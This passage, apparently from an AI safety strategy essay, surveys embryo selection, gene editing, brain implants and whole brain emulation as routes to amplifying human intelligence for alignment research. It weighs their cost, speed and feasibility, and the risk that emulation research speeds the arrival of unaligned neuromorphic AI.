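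Outside the industry, opinion is much more cautious. *Foretelling the Future*, a 2025 review, describes polygenic screening as still experimental and says most of the data come from modelling rather than clinical outcomes. Effects on intelligence can hardly be measured yet, since children whose parents chose them for intelligence in 2023 are still toddlers. Ishii (2026), in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection*, expects the practice to spread despite the uncertainty and wants policymakers to consider prohibiting it, with possible exceptions later for serious diseases that begin in adulthood.

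Hank Greely, a Stanford law professor who specialises in biomedical technology, goes further in Fortune's *Silicon Valley sets its sights on building the perfect baby* (2025), saying that scientists "know almost nothing about" the genetics of traits such as intelligence. He is right that the mechanisms are poorly understood, since researchers rarely know what a given variant does in the brain. But his claim is too strong if applied to prediction, because genetic scores still distinguished between siblings even in the twin study by Lin and colleagues, where they lost half their accuracy.

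### Repeating the selection in a laboratory

The gain from a single round of selection levels off, but breeders select repeatedly. They mate the best animals and choose among the offspring, so each round begins from a higher average. If each round among human embryos added 5 points, ten rounds would add 50, or somewhat less in practice because selection uses up genetic variation.

With ordinary reproduction this would take centuries. Laboratory-grown eggs and sperm would remove most of the wait. A technician would take stem cells from the best embryo, turn them into eggs or sperm, combine these into new embryos and select again, without anyone being born in between. Shulman and Bostrom described this possibility in 2014 and thought it could turn modest effects into very large ones.

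Benson-Tilsen prefers a version that works with single cells. Meiosis, the cell division that makes eggs and sperm, shuffles a person's chromosomes and passes on half of them. If scientists could trigger meiosis in cells grown in a dish, they could keep the best of the resulting half-sets, fuse them into full sets and repeat. He estimates, very roughly, that $100,000 and a few months would then be enough to produce a genome with a polygenic score more than 10 standard deviations above average.

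A high score only partly predicts high intelligence, so Benson-Tilsen multiplies the 10 standard deviations by an accuracy of one third, the figure for strangers, and gets 3.3 standard deviations of IQ, or about 50 points. The gain would be about 25 points with the halved accuracy of 0.17, and about 68 with Herasight's 0.45. All three fall short of his target of 105 points above average. At an accuracy of one third, reaching that target would require a score 21 standard deviations above average, although more accurate scores or exceptional parents would reduce that.

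A score of 10 standard deviations is also far outside the range researchers have studied. *Charting the cognitive development of children using adult 'polygenic g scores'*, published in December 2025, found that the relationship between scores and outcomes stays linear to the ends of the human range. People who scored three standard deviations above average were one to two standard deviations above average in cognitive and educational outcomes as adults. This is good evidence that the effects add up within the existing human range, but nobody knows how far beyond it the relationship stays linear.

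GeneSmith and kman argue from farm animals that genetic changes can push a trait far beyond its natural range. Breeders have made chickens about 40 standard deviations heavier than their wild ancestors, mostly by combining existing genetic variants in the same bird. These chickens are not very healthy, which GeneSmith and kman attribute to breeders caring more about meat than health. Breeders also had many generations to notice problems. The first enhanced children would have no earlier generations to learn from, so GeneSmith and kman would stay near the limits of natural human variation at first.

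Eggs and sperm carry epigenetic marks, chemical marks that control which genes are active in the embryo, and cells grown in a dish usually have the wrong ones. Benson-Tilsen calls restoring the right marks the main technical bottleneck and says that scientists don't yet fully understand what the marks should be or how to produce them.

According to GeneSmith and kman, half a dozen start-ups were trying to make eggs from stem cells in early 2025, and none had a working method. One, Conception, had raised $38 million. After talking to a founder of another, Ovelle, GeneSmith guessed that $50 million might make success come about a year sooner. These companies have a market even if nobody wants smarter children, because many couples cannot produce enough eggs of their own.

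Moving chosen chromosomes from several natural sperm into one egg with very fine instruments might avoid the epigenetic problem altogether, because the chromosomes would already carry the right marks. GeneSmith and kman think this could work within a couple of years if the research is straightforward, but say almost nobody has tried it.

### Editing embryos

Editing an embryo's genes could raise IQ more than selecting among embryos. GeneSmith and kman calculate that the best of 500 embryos would be about 12 IQ points above the parents' average, while an embryo with 500 edits would be about 50 points above it. Each additional edit contributes its own effect, but selection relies on chance to produce a good combination of variants, and each additional embryo is less likely than the last to be the best so far.

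Unlike selection, editing requires knowing which genetic variants affect the brain. Neighbouring variants usually pass from parent to child together, so a score can use a variant that has no effect itself as a marker for the one beside it that does. Editing the marker would achieve nothing. For most clusters of neighbouring variants, the data give only the probability that each one is the cause. The estimate of 50 points allows for this uncertainty, but it comes from a model, and its source cites no experiment in which editing made an animal more intelligent.

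The simplest technique is to inject the editing tool CRISPR into a newly fertilised egg. He Jiankui, a Chinese scientist, did this in 2018, and GeneSmith and kman report that the three children were healthy six years later. But the number of edits is limited, because the cell starts to divide after about a day and too much of the editing material kills it. GeneSmith and kman think perhaps five edits are possible. Five edits might prevent an inherited disease but would have almost no effect on intelligence, which depends on thousands of variants.

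To make hundreds of edits, scientists would have to work on stem cells in a dish, where they can check each batch for errors and discard the damaged cells. They would then have to turn an edited cell into an embryo, but human stem cells normally lose the ability to form a whole body soon after they leave the embryo. In December 2023, Sergiy Velychko and his colleagues published a way to restore this ability with an altered version of a protein called Sox2. GeneSmith and kman report that in mice, the altered protein raised the share of stem-cell-derived animals that survived to adulthood by 800 percent. In one cell line, 90 percent of the embryos led to live births.

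The results in human cells are promising but much more limited. Velychko's human cells could join the part of a mouse embryo that becomes the body, and they showed most of the expected chemical signs. They can't form a placenta, so each edited embryo would need a donor embryo to supply one. Some epigenetic marks also disappeared as the cells grew. The next step is to make healthy monkeys, which Velychko expected to cost $4 million, but he had not found the money by February 2025.

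Editing itself was even further behind. GeneSmith and kman put the record at about 10 cumulative edits in a stem cell, while their estimate of a 50-point gain assumes about 500. They hoped $8 million would let their company demonstrate dozens or hundreds of edits.

Law and public opinion are further obstacles. In the United States, a clause that Congress adds to the annual budget bars the Food and Drug Administration from considering applications for heritable editing. GeneSmith and kman count more than a dozen countries with no law against it and five more that allow exceptions, mostly for health. Investors became interested again in 2025, which alarmed many bioethicists. Greely told NPR that Silicon Valley's habit of breaking things is worse in this field because "the things you are breaking are babies" (*The tech behind genetically modified babies is getting a reboot*, 2025).

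### Waiting for a child to grow up

Every method discussed so far produces a baby. Replying to the March 2026 essay *New cause area: human intelligence amplification*, a reader objects that an enhanced child born today would not be an active researcher for at least 20 to 25 years. Embryo selection is available now, so a child born through it would not be doing research until the late 2040s or early 2050s. For repeated selection or large-scale editing, the 20 to 25 years would start only after somebody had invented the technique and shown that it is safe. A very gifted child might start research at 16 or 17, but this would save only a few years.

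The promising methods are therefore slow, and embryo selection, the only method that exists today, is slow and weak. Whether 25 years is too long depends on when AGI arrives. GeneSmith and kman themselves give more than even odds that AI will have taken over the world before the first enhanced children grow up. They call the children a backup plan and think the plan would matter in perhaps 10 to 20 percent of possible futures, where AGI takes a long time or a war or disaster delays it. In a comment on Benson-Tilsen's overview, someone who spent years researching enhancement before moving to AI alignment agrees that germline engineering could do a lot over several generations, but doubts there is time for even one.

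Benson-Tilsen answers that people probably do have time. He adds that delaying AGI is useful only if someone has a way out that needs the extra time. The March 2026 essay makes a more careful case. According to the reader's summary, it argues that if AGI is 40 or 50 years away, bringing enhancement forward by 10 years would still reduce the risk by a meaningful amount. This argument holds for those timelines, and the sums involved are small compared with what companies spend on AI, but enhancement would not help if AGI comes within 15 years.

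None of these methods can therefore be the modest act that saves the world from a rival six months or two years behind the leading developer. They fail Yudkowsky's test mainly because they are too slow. They do much better on safety, since a genome-reading laboratory poses no risk of world takeover and no step clearly requires an AI.

### Editing the brains of adults

If the same edits worked in adults, existing alignment researchers could take the treatment themselves, without waiting for edited children to grow up. GeneSmith and kman originally hoped for this, and wrote in *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence With Gene Editing May Be Possible* (2023) that they had found no known fundamental barrier.

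Their plan resembles an mRNA vaccine. A doctor would inject tiny bubbles of fat into a vein. Each bubble would contain RNA instructions for building a gene editor, along with a guide that directs the editor to its target. The bubbles would have to escape the liver, which traps most such particles, and cross the barrier between the blood and the brain. Another team had already carried a cancer drug across that barrier by attaching a small protein to the particles that held it, although that team was not targeting neurons. A brain cell that received the instructions would make the editor, which would then change the cell's DNA. The newer editors cut only one strand of the DNA at a time, so they make far fewer mistakes than the original CRISPR.

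By multiplying several factors, GeneSmith and kman estimate that gene editing would give an adult 21 percent of the benefit of perfect edits in an embryo. They expect half of the intended edits to succeed in an average cell. They guess that a variant has half the effect in an adult that it has from conception, because some genes act while the brain is forming. They also deduct smaller amounts for variants that the editing tools cannot reach, variants that are too risky to edit, and accidental damage. With the genetic data of 2023, perfect edits in an embryo would have added at most about 30 IQ points, so an adult would gain about 6.

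That is no better than embryo selection, but GeneSmith and kman argue that better data would increase the gain. Their model relied on data from about 135,000 people with both DNA and intelligence scores. With three million people, it gave an adult gain of more than 100 points from 2,500 edits and more than 15 points from 250. A consumer DNA-testing company could gather such data by asking its customers to take an intelligence test. The main obstacle is that universities and public funders avoid research on the genetics of intelligence.

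The biology is harder. Excluding experiments on repeated copies of one gene, the most edits GeneSmith and kman could find in a single human cell were 31 with one type of editor and 3 with the more versatile type. Other researchers had used the versatile type to make 8 edits in wheat. The human cells were in a dish and unusually easy to edit, whereas the treatment would need hundreds of edits in most of the roughly 200 billion cells of a living brain. Different cells would also end up with different sets of edits. GeneSmith and kman are reassured that a neuron has gathered about 1,500 random mutations by age 45 and usually still works, but deliberate edits would fall more often in parts of the genome that matter.

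In the comments on *Significantly Enhancing Adult Intelligence*, the manager of a laboratory that modifies immune cells agrees that choosing and making the edits is relatively easy, and that the hard part is delivering the editors inside a living body at any scale.

The weakest assumption in the model is that variants have half their effect in adults. Activity of one gene that guides young neurons falls about 80-fold between the second trimester of pregnancy and age 27, and editing it in an adult would presumably do nothing. The best reason to hope that editing would work in adults is that genes involved in the connections between neurons stay active throughout life. No study has measured the average effect of editing these variants in adults, because every study of them compares people who were born with them. Benson-Tilsen sets an optimistic ceiling of two or three standard deviations,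 partly because an adult has already passed the childhood periods when the brain learns most easily.

That ceiling is high enough that a researcher with an IQ of 145 who gained 30 to 45 points would be as smart as the smartest people who have ever lived, or smarter. But GeneSmith and kman gave themselves only a 10 percent chance of having something ready for human testing within five years, by the end of 2028. They planned to work first through cell cultures, mice, cows and chimpanzees, and then to treat a human brain disease before trying to enhance anyone. Their later essay concentrates on embryos.

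### Brain-computer interfaces

An implant could start working in an adult as soon as surgeons had fitted it. Benson-Tilsen thinks connecting the brain to a computer would do little for original thought, because nobody knows how to write a program that does something useful with the signals of neurons. He would rather connect brain tissue to other brain tissue, because neurons can already use signals from their neighbours. About half of the human brain consists of long fibres between distant regions, compared with a tenth of a rodent's, which suggests that communication over distance matters for intelligence. Implants might increase this communication, either within one brain or between two.

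Present devices have too few connections for this. Benson-Tilsen puts the number at fewer than 10,000 and thinks that more than a million would probably be needed for a major effect on problem-solving. A commenter in *What does LessWrong/EA think of human intelligence* estimates that the implants made by Neuralink, the best-known company in the field, fall short of the bundle of fibres that joins the two halves of the brain by a factor of about 100,000. Both figures are guesses, and they are far enough apart that the number required remains very uncertain.

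Adding more of today's electrodes would not be safe, because they kill more neurons than they record. They also carry signals in only one direction, whereas natural connections send chemical feedback that may be important for learning. Linking two people might take about a hundredth as many connections as enlarging one brain, and Benson-Tilsen expects that someone will be able to try it fairly soon. He is not sure it would help much with hard philosophical problems. People can already talk to each other, so a link would speed up their exchange of thoughts without necessarily improving the thoughts themselves.

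His other suggestions for adults are even more speculative. Surgeons might transplant more than 100 million laboratory-grown neurons into a brain, but nobody can yet grow neurons of good quality, and the new tissue might not connect properly with the existing tissue. Doctors might also find a few signalling molecules that restore an adult brain's childhood capacity to learn, unless that capacity is permanently lost. He briefly dismisses stimulant drugs, brain training and better sleep because none of them makes people smarter than they already are on their best days.

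### Whether adult methods avoid the delay

Adult methods would avoid the 20-year wait for children to grow up, but they would first have to be invented, and nobody can estimate how long that would take. This could still be an improvement, because money, luck or better tools might shorten the research, while childhood takes about as long however much people spend. No adult method has yet produced a measured gain in general intelligence large enough to matter, in people or in animals.

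In a 2008 chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, Yudkowsky argued that people who hope to improve brains first and avoid the dangerous theory of AI are choosing the harder engineering problem. He compared raising an existing brain to superhuman intelligence with enlarging a bird, step by step, to the size of a Boeing 747 while keeping it alive, able to fly and free of much suffering. He thought it would be easier to build the airliner from scratch.

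The bird analogy is a strong argument against implants and transplants, which require an engineer to add something new to an organ that nobody understands while keeping the patient well. It is weaker against genetic methods, which copy variants that already make some people smarter than others and require no theory of how thinking works. But much of the effect of genetic methods depends on acting before the brain develops, so the analogy applies more strongly the closer a method comes to rebuilding a finished brain.

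*FAQ: Why not develop weak human intelligence amplification* argues that a smaller, quicker gain in adults would not be much easier to achieve than a large one, because the hard part is finding any method that there is good reason to believe raises general intelligence at all. Such a method could probably be developed into a strong one. If that is right, adult enhancement depends on a discovery not yet made, and the first convincing gain of even 5 points in an adult would be important as a sign that much larger gains are probably achievable.

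## Brain uploading: the technical steps and the danger of partial success

Brain uploading, or whole brain emulation, would run the brain's existing design on a computer. Researchers would scan one person's brain in great detail and build a computer model that thinks and behaves as that person did. They would not have to improve a living organ that nobody fully understands or wait for a child to grow up, and they could copy the finished program and run it faster. But no one has yet produced a faithful emulation of even a worm's brain, and AI developers might learn from the research how to build an AGI long before anyone produces an upload.

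Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, drew up the roadmap that later work builds on, after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They distinguish an emulation from a simulation. A simulation only has to produce the same behaviour as the brain, while an emulation has to produce it in the same way. In their notation, a brain in state x(t) receives inputs I, moves to a new state and produces outputs O:

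x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

A model with its own rules, F and G, simulates the brain if the same inputs lead to nearly the same outputs. It emulates the brain only if F is the same as the brain's f, apart from a relabelling of the states. No model could follow a real brain exactly, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic, so tiny differences grow. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest a looser standard. The model's errors need only be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the upload does something the original person might have done.

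Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) updated the roadmap in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* and kept the distinction between simulation and emulation. Their example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It might copy the writer's style convincingly, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either remember or report that it did not. A language model trained on an alignment researcher's papers would likewise be an ordinary AI with the researcher's manner, and we would have no special reason to trust it with a problem the researcher had never written about.

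### Preserving, imaging and tracing a brain

Researchers first record the living animal's brain activity, which they will later need to set up and test the model. They then kill the animal, preserve its brain with chemicals, and cut it into slices a few tens of nanometres thick. An electron microscope can photograph these slices in enough detail to show the synapses, the junctions where one neuron passes signals to another. Software aligns the images and traces each neuron from slice to slice, and human proofreaders correct its mistakes. The result is a connectome, a map of the neurons and the connections between them.

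The procedure destroys the brain, so an alignment researcher who volunteered for it would have to die first. In an appendix, Sandberg and Bostrom discuss non-destructive scanning and gradual replacement of brain parts, but existing connectomes all come from dead tissue.

All these steps are harder with a large brain than with a small sample. Fixatives and stains spread slowly through tissue, so a recipe that works on a cubic millimetre may fail in the middle of a human brain. Electron microscopes are slow and show little of the brain's chemistry, such as which receptors a synapse has. Expansion microscopy may help with both problems. A gel swells the tissue until a light microscope can resolve the synapses, and labels can mark particular proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues report that one version is sharp enough to trace neurons in mouse cortex, and that another has imaged whole mouse brains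 far faster than electron microscopes can, though in less detail. Researchers have yet to combine that speed with the sharper version's detail.

Tracing neurons is hard in mammals because the neurons are long and have many branches, and missing a single branch can leave many of a neuron's synapses out of the reconstruction. AI programs already do most of the tracing. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, the latest programs make so few errors that proofreading should cost only about as much as imaging.

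Complete connectomes still exist only for small animals. In 2024, a large collaboration published the wiring of an adult female fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons and more than 50 million synapses. Google Research has since announced a complete map of a male fly's brain in *A connectomics milestone*. For the mouse, the main result is a map of a cubic millimetre of visual cortex, which the MICrONS project published in 2025. The sample contains about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses, and people have proofread only a small fraction of the neurons. The largest human sample has about the same volume and contains about 16,000 neurons, of which people have fully proofread 104.

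The table compares five animals, mostly with figures from Zanichelli and colleagues.

| Animal | Neurons | Wiring mapped | Neurons recorded at once | What the models do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm | 302 | About ten whole nervous systems | About 50% | Reproduce some basic behaviours in a simulated body |
| Larval zebrafish | About 100,000 | Whole brain imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% | Predict activity that controls eye movements |
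| Fruit fly | About 140,000 | Whole brain, both sexes | Tens of thousands | Predict which neurons respond in feeding and grooming |
| Mouse | About 70 million | 0.2% of the brain | About 1 million, or 1% | Imitate pieces of cortex, with partly guessed wiring |
| Human | About 86 billion | 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny samples from patients | Test whether computers can handle the scale |

### Inferring how the cells behave

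A connectome shows which neurons are connected, but modelling a brain also requires knowing how strongly each synapse acts, how quickly each neuron responds and what makes it fire. Zanichelli and colleagues call inferring function from structure an unsolved challenge, and it is the largest gap in the process. The clearest example is the roundworm *C. elegans*. Biologists published the wiring of its 302 neurons in 1986, and forty years later models reproduce some of its behaviours, but none reproduces them all.

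Results from the fruit fly are more encouraging. Philip Shiu, who co-wrote the 2025 report, led a team that built a model of the whole fly brain from the connectome. Every neuron in the model is the same simple unit, which fires when its summed inputs pass a threshold. The team estimated from the microscope images which neurons excite their neighbours and which inhibit them. The model correctly predicted many of the neurons that respond when a fly tastes sugar or cleans its antennae, so researchers can learn a good deal about simple reflexes from wiring alone. But the model does not learn, and its success at reflexes is little evidence that such crude neurons could support a train of thought.

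Another team modelled the fly's visual system in 2024 and handled the missing information differently. It took the wiring from the connectome and found the unknown connection strengths by training the model to detect motion, much as developers train an ordinary AI. The trained model's neurons behaved much like the real ones. But training finds values that work for the task, and these may differ from the fly's own values. Detecting motion is a narrow task, and the wiring leaves few ways to do it. A human brain can do many more things, and in many more ways, so a model that passed its training tests could still differ from the original person.

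Recordings of the living brain would narrow the possibilities. Zanichelli and colleagues report that no one has recorded more than 90 percent of the neurons in any animal at once while distinguishing each cell. The most common method, calcium imaging, makes active neurons glow, but it usually takes only 1 to 30 pictures a second and misses many signals. Even perfect recordings might not be enough. If a neuron falls silent, for example, another neuron may have inhibited it, or its usual input may have stopped. To find out which, an experimenter has to switch neurons on and off and see what changes. Researchers can do this in worms, fish and flies with optogenetics, which uses light to control genetically altered neurons.

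Zanichelli and colleagues expect that recording the whole human brain at the level of single cells will probably always be out of reach, for physical and ethical reasons. They propose instead to study small animals in which everything can be measured, learn how a neuron's structure and chemistry determine its behaviour, and then apply that rule to mammals. The MICrONS project took an early step in this direction by recording about 75,000 neurons in a living mouse before mapping its cortex. There is some evidence that the plan could work, since the size of a synapse in mouse cortex predicts its electrical strength. But synaptic strength is only one of the many quantities a model needs, and the plan assumes that a rule learned mainly from flies and fish will hold for human neurons.

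Learning may be even harder to copy. When a person learns something, synapses strengthen or weaken, neurons' branches grow and shrink, and genes in the neurons switch on and off over minutes, hours or days. A scan captures none of this change because it shows the brain at one moment. A model without these changes might behave like the original person for half a minute and then diverge. It could not form new concepts or lasting memories, so it could not do research. Since alignment researchers would be uploaded to solve a problem that nobody has solved, a model that cannot learn would be nearly useless as a pivotal act, however lifelike it seemed in conversation.

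### Running the model and checking it

Computing power is the least serious obstacle. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that simulating a mouse brain with simplified neurons would take about a hundred trillion arithmetic operations per second (0.1 petaFLOP/s) and 1 to 2 terabytes of memory. A single top AI chip of 2025 is fast enough but has only 288 gigabytes of memory. At the same memory per neuron, 15 to 30 kilobytes, a human brain would need 1.3 to 2.6 petabytes. That is the memory of about 4,500 to 9,000 such chips, and AI companies already run larger clusters.

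These figures are probably too low for a real upload, because they use simplified neurons and because the chips would also have to exchange signals very quickly. Running uploads faster would also take more computing. Arbital's example of fifty researchers running 10,000 times faster than people would take half a million times as much computing as one copy at normal speed. Still, engineers have run simplified networks approaching the size of a human brain, though those networks lack a real person's wiring and the rules by which that person's neurons behave.

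The last step is to check that the model acts like the original. Researchers can compare its activity with recordings they did not use to build it, place it in a simulated body and watch what it does, or disturb it and the real brain in the same way and compare the responses. Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no agreed standard for these checks. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90 percent of the neurons, however faithful it is. A human upload would be especially hard to check because nobody could have recorded most of the original's neurons. Friends could question it about shared memories, but this would catch a missing memory much more reliably than a slight change in what the person cared about.

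A Stanford initiative aims to build a "digital twin" of the human brain by training a model on data that scientists plan to collect over five years, though its usefulness and feasibility remain in question (The Transmitter, *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human*, 2026). A model trained to match recordings is a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense unless its inner workings also match the brain's. The project could therefore succeed completely and greatly help medicine without bringing uploading much closer.

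The philosopher Brad Saad (2025), who has no stake in any of these projects, calls progress towards detailed emulations of the human brain modest compared with progress in AI, and thinks they may not be feasible for decades. The small size of the field makes this plausible. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation, and fewer than 5,000 including neighbouring fields.

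### How much a whole brain would cost

The amount of data depends on the resolution. At 10 nanometres per point, a cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ points (100,000 along each side), which take up a petabyte at one byte each. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that a whole mouse brain would require about an exabyte, or a thousand petabytes. A mouse brain has a volume of about 500 cubic millimetres, so their estimate works out to about 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre.

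A human brain has a volume of about 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Imaging it at 1 to 2 petabytes per cubic millimetre would produce 1.2 to 2.4 zettabytes of data (a zettabyte is a million petabytes). Zanichelli and colleagues give 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, or about 1.7 to 2.3 petabytes per cubic millimetre. They also report that new methods can compress such images up to 128-fold. If that worked for a whole human brain without losing anything important, the data would fit in 16 to 22 exabytes, which would be expensive but plausible to store.

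Money is a bigger problem. The original worm connectome cost an estimated $16,500 per neuron in today's prices, and recent work on larval zebrafish costs roughly $100 per neuron. At that rate, a mouse brain would cost about $7 billion and a human brain about $8.6 trillion. Mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace than those of a young fish, so the same methods would cost more per neuron. Mapping a human brain for $10 billion would require a cost of about 12 cents per neuron, an 860-fold reduction from the zebrafish figure. The 165-fold reduction from the worm to the zebrafish took about 40 years, although the newest tracing software may make the next reduction much faster.

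Five electron microscopes took about six months to image the MICrONS sample. At that rate, they would need 250 years to image a whole mouse brain, and a hundred microscopes would need more than 12 years. Current projects aim to image 10 cubic millimetres, or 2 to 3 percent of a mouse brain. A human brain is about 2,400 times as large as a mouse's, so no plausible number of today's microscopes could image one before the deadlines that worry Yudkowsky. Expansion microscopy might change that, but it would not by itself change the time needed to learn how neurons behave, which can't be estimated from the number of microscopes.

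### How the research could produce a dangerous AI first

Uploading would be slow and expensive, and attempting it might also lead to the unaligned neuromorphic AI on Arbital's list of catastrophes. Such an AI would learn at least as well as a human brain, but it would not be a copy of anyone. It would have no human childhood, and its builders might have left out whatever makes people care about one another.

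Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies what neuroscience implies for AI safety, has given the most detailed reasons to expect this order of events. He thinks the human cortex runs much the same learning algorithm throughout. A person's knowledge takes up an enormous number of synapses, but the algorithm could be quite compact. A programmer who understood it would not need anyone's connectome and could start with an untrained network and let it learn, as developers do with AI today.

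Byrnes also doubts that anyone could copy a brain without understanding it. He compares the attempt to running an old video game by simulating every transistor in the machine. He says the fastest modern computer could not run Pong, a game from 1972, at normal speed this way. Programmers run old games easily because they know what the machine was meant to compute and can ignore the rest. If uploading requires the same kind of knowledge about the brain, somebody will have that knowledge before any uploads exist, and could use it to build an AGI. Byrnes thinks uploads are very unlikely to come before AGI, even if governments or donors made a special effort.

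Byrnes's comparison with Pong exaggerates, because nobody has to simulate a brain molecule by molecule. Computers can already run very large numbers of simplified neurons, as the memory estimates above suggest. But researchers have to know which details they can safely leave out, and Zanichelli and colleagues list this among the field's central unanswered questions. To find out, researchers would build simpler and simpler neurons and see which of them still learn as real ones do. That comes close to discovering how the brain learns, which supports Byrnes's conclusion.

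To upload a particular person, researchers need all 1.2 million cubic millimetres of the brain, because that person's memories and character are spread through it. But if the cortex runs one algorithm throughout, studying a few cubic millimetres very closely might be enough to discover it. Gaining this dangerous knowledge could therefore take a tiny fraction of the resources needed for an upload, and for that reason alone it would probably happen first.

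Critics of emulation research conclude that it does harm until it succeeds completely. Science advances in pieces, so a project working toward a first upload will at some point be able to imitate single neurons for long periods, or small pieces of cortex, or the learning of one brain region. AI developers can use each of these abilities, but none of them produces a person who could help with alignment. A project that stalls after solving 90 percent of the problem will therefore have advanced AI a great deal without contributing to safety.

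Working in secret and filling gaps in knowledge with machine learning are obvious precautions, but neither helps much. Secrecy would be hard to keep because the project would need many specialists for many years, and people change jobs. Machine learning, which the team that modelled the fly's visual system used to fill such gaps, makes the model more capable but not more human. The case for trusting an upload is that it copies a person whom others already had reason to trust, and every part that comes from training instead of the person weakens that case.

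The startup Flourish is already deliberately looking for the brain's algorithm. Deutscher (2026) covered its funding round in *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*. According to *Flourish, une startup soutenue par Jeff Bezos, lève 500 millions de dollars*, Thomas Reardon and Rob Williams founded the company to discover the fundamental algorithm of thought through experiments on biological brains. They want to build AI that uses less energy than today's and keeps learning after training. The $500 million would not pay for a tenth of a mouse connectome at zebrafish prices, but it could pay for very close study of a few small pieces of cortex. Nobody knows whether Flourish will succeed, but the investment shows that investors will pay for partial knowledge of the brain even if they have no interest in uploading.

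### The 2011 workshop

People close to MIRI were once more optimistic about emulation. Anna Salamon, who worked for MIRI when it was called the Singularity Institute, reports an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011). The vast majority of participants believed that emulation would allow a safer approach to AGI. Salamon and Carl Shulman expected a world with uploads to change, and in a talk, *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, she described emulation as an unstable stage that might help people build safe AI.

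In late 2011 the institute held another workshop, and Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report. The participants put the chance of a good outcome at about 14 percent if people built AI from scratch before there were uploads. Despite these low odds, their best guess was that humanity should not speed up the technologies that lead to emulation. They thought neuromorphic AI was likely to arrive before uploads, so a push for uploading might produce that instead. The deciding factor was that work on emulation would, if anything, bring superhuman AI sooner, which they thought was worse.

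The two results are compatible because it can be good for uploads to arrive first but bad to work towards them, if that work is more likely to produce something else. The 2011 conclusion was only a small group's collective guess, and the way the estimates were gathered had many acknowledged shortcomings.

A reader objected at the time that neurons are no more an AI than transistors are. Someone who can imitate a single neuron perfectly still has to work out how to connect billions of them into a mind, which might be as hard as building an AI from ordinary electronics. The reply was that evolution shaped neurons for making intelligence, whereas nobody designed transistors for that purpose, and that the brain is a working example of how to arrange neurons. This is convincing, but it supports only the claim that neuroscience would help AI developers. How much it would help depends on how close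 they are to AGI by other means, and since 2011 they have come much closer with methods that owe little to recent brain science. If those methods lead to AGI within a few years, emulation research will not have time to make things much worse or better.

### Whether mapping a brain reveals how it thinks

The oldest reply to these worries is in the 2008 roadmap, where Sandberg and Bostrom argue that emulation requires a database of the brain's parts and "the local update rules that change brain states from moment to moment," not an understanding of the brain as a whole. Someone could have both and still not know how the parts produce intelligence, much as a person can copy a book in a language he cannot read. If so, uploads could arrive before anyone knew the brain's algorithm well enough to use it in AI. However, the same roadmap lists brain-inspired engineering based on partial results, including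 its use in AI, as a benefit of the research, which in 2008 seemed to be a reason to fund the work.

Carboncopies' *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* gives a similar reply. Randal Koene, who founded the organisation to promote emulation, discussed with Sandberg whether the necessary neuroscience would speed up AI. They concluded that this neuroscience would not necessarily reveal the algorithms behind intelligence and might not help AI research much, because emulation depends more on other advances than on understanding those algorithms. They may be right about scanning and tracing, but their argument is weaker for the cells' behaviour. An upload that can do research has to learn, so its local update rules must include the rules by which its synapses change. Those rules are a large part of what Byrnes means by the brain's algorithm.

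Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, agree that the order of discoveries matters. They think emulation is probably safer if it comes early, while computers are still slow, because uploads would change the world more gradually. They also suggest, with less confidence, that it may be safer to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. Someone could accept this argument about which order is best and still expect Byrnes's order in practice, because it does not show that scanning without understanding is possible. Computers have become much faster since 2014, so the chance to have uploads on slow machines may already have passed.

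Eckersley and Sandberg's policy advice conflicts more directly with the fear of neuromorphic AI. They think openness would make emulation safer if computers can be made secure, and in that case they tentatively recommend open scientific methods and free software. If computers are hopelessly insecure, they think openness may be more dangerous. Their concern is who controls the uploads and the machines they run on. But a project that publishes everything also gives its partial results to every AI developer, even if computers are secure. Their advice is sensible only if those results are not very useful for building AI, which Byrnes and the critics dispute.

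Byrnes himself defends one part of emulation research. He thinks connectomes are fairly harmless because a map of the synapses mainly shows what an animal has learned. The dangerous knowledge is how it learns, which thousands of neuroscientists have already studied in small pieces of cortex on small grants, so a map of a whole brain would add little. He also hopes such a map would help with alignment. Regions outside the cortex, such as the hypothalamus, contain thousands of small groups of neurons that produce hunger, loneliness, affection and other drives. If researchers knew which of them make people kind, they might build something similar into an AGI. Neuroscientists now describe about ten of these groups a year in detail, and a connectome would show them where to look first.

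This defence justifies only a limited programme. An upload would require more than a map of the wiring. It would also require research on how neurons behave and change, which is the part Byrnes considers dangerous. Critics of emulation research are only slightly persuaded even about connectomes, because the microscopes and software that map a hypothalamus can also map a piece of cortex, and the researchers who build these tools will have little say in which part of the brain an AI company studies.

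## Could a narrow AI do the science?

Enhancement and uploading both depend on science that nobody has done yet. Biologists don't know how to give laboratory-grown eggs the right epigenetic marks or how to make hundreds of edits throughout a living brain, and neuroscientists can't tell how a neuron behaves from a picture of it. Either project is a weak pivotal act only if an AI too limited to be dangerous can do that science.

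### Shallow and deep thought

In the "Late 2021 MIRI Conversations", a series of written conversations published by MIRI, Ngo and Yudkowsky argued about what limited AI could do. Their main example in the session on science was GPT-3, a language model from 2020. Both thought of it as a shallow thinker, which relies on an enormous store of memorised patterns. A deep thinker can also handle a problem unlike any it has met before.

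Ngo expected narrow AI to become better at research than people of low intelligence before anyone built an AGI. Those people are still general intelligences, with brains much like Einstein's, so he thought it would be a strange coincidence if narrow AI overtook them but stalled before it reached Einstein's level. Yudkowsky's view involved no such coincidence, because he suspected that narrow AI would stall below even the least able people. Ngo called this a strong prediction.

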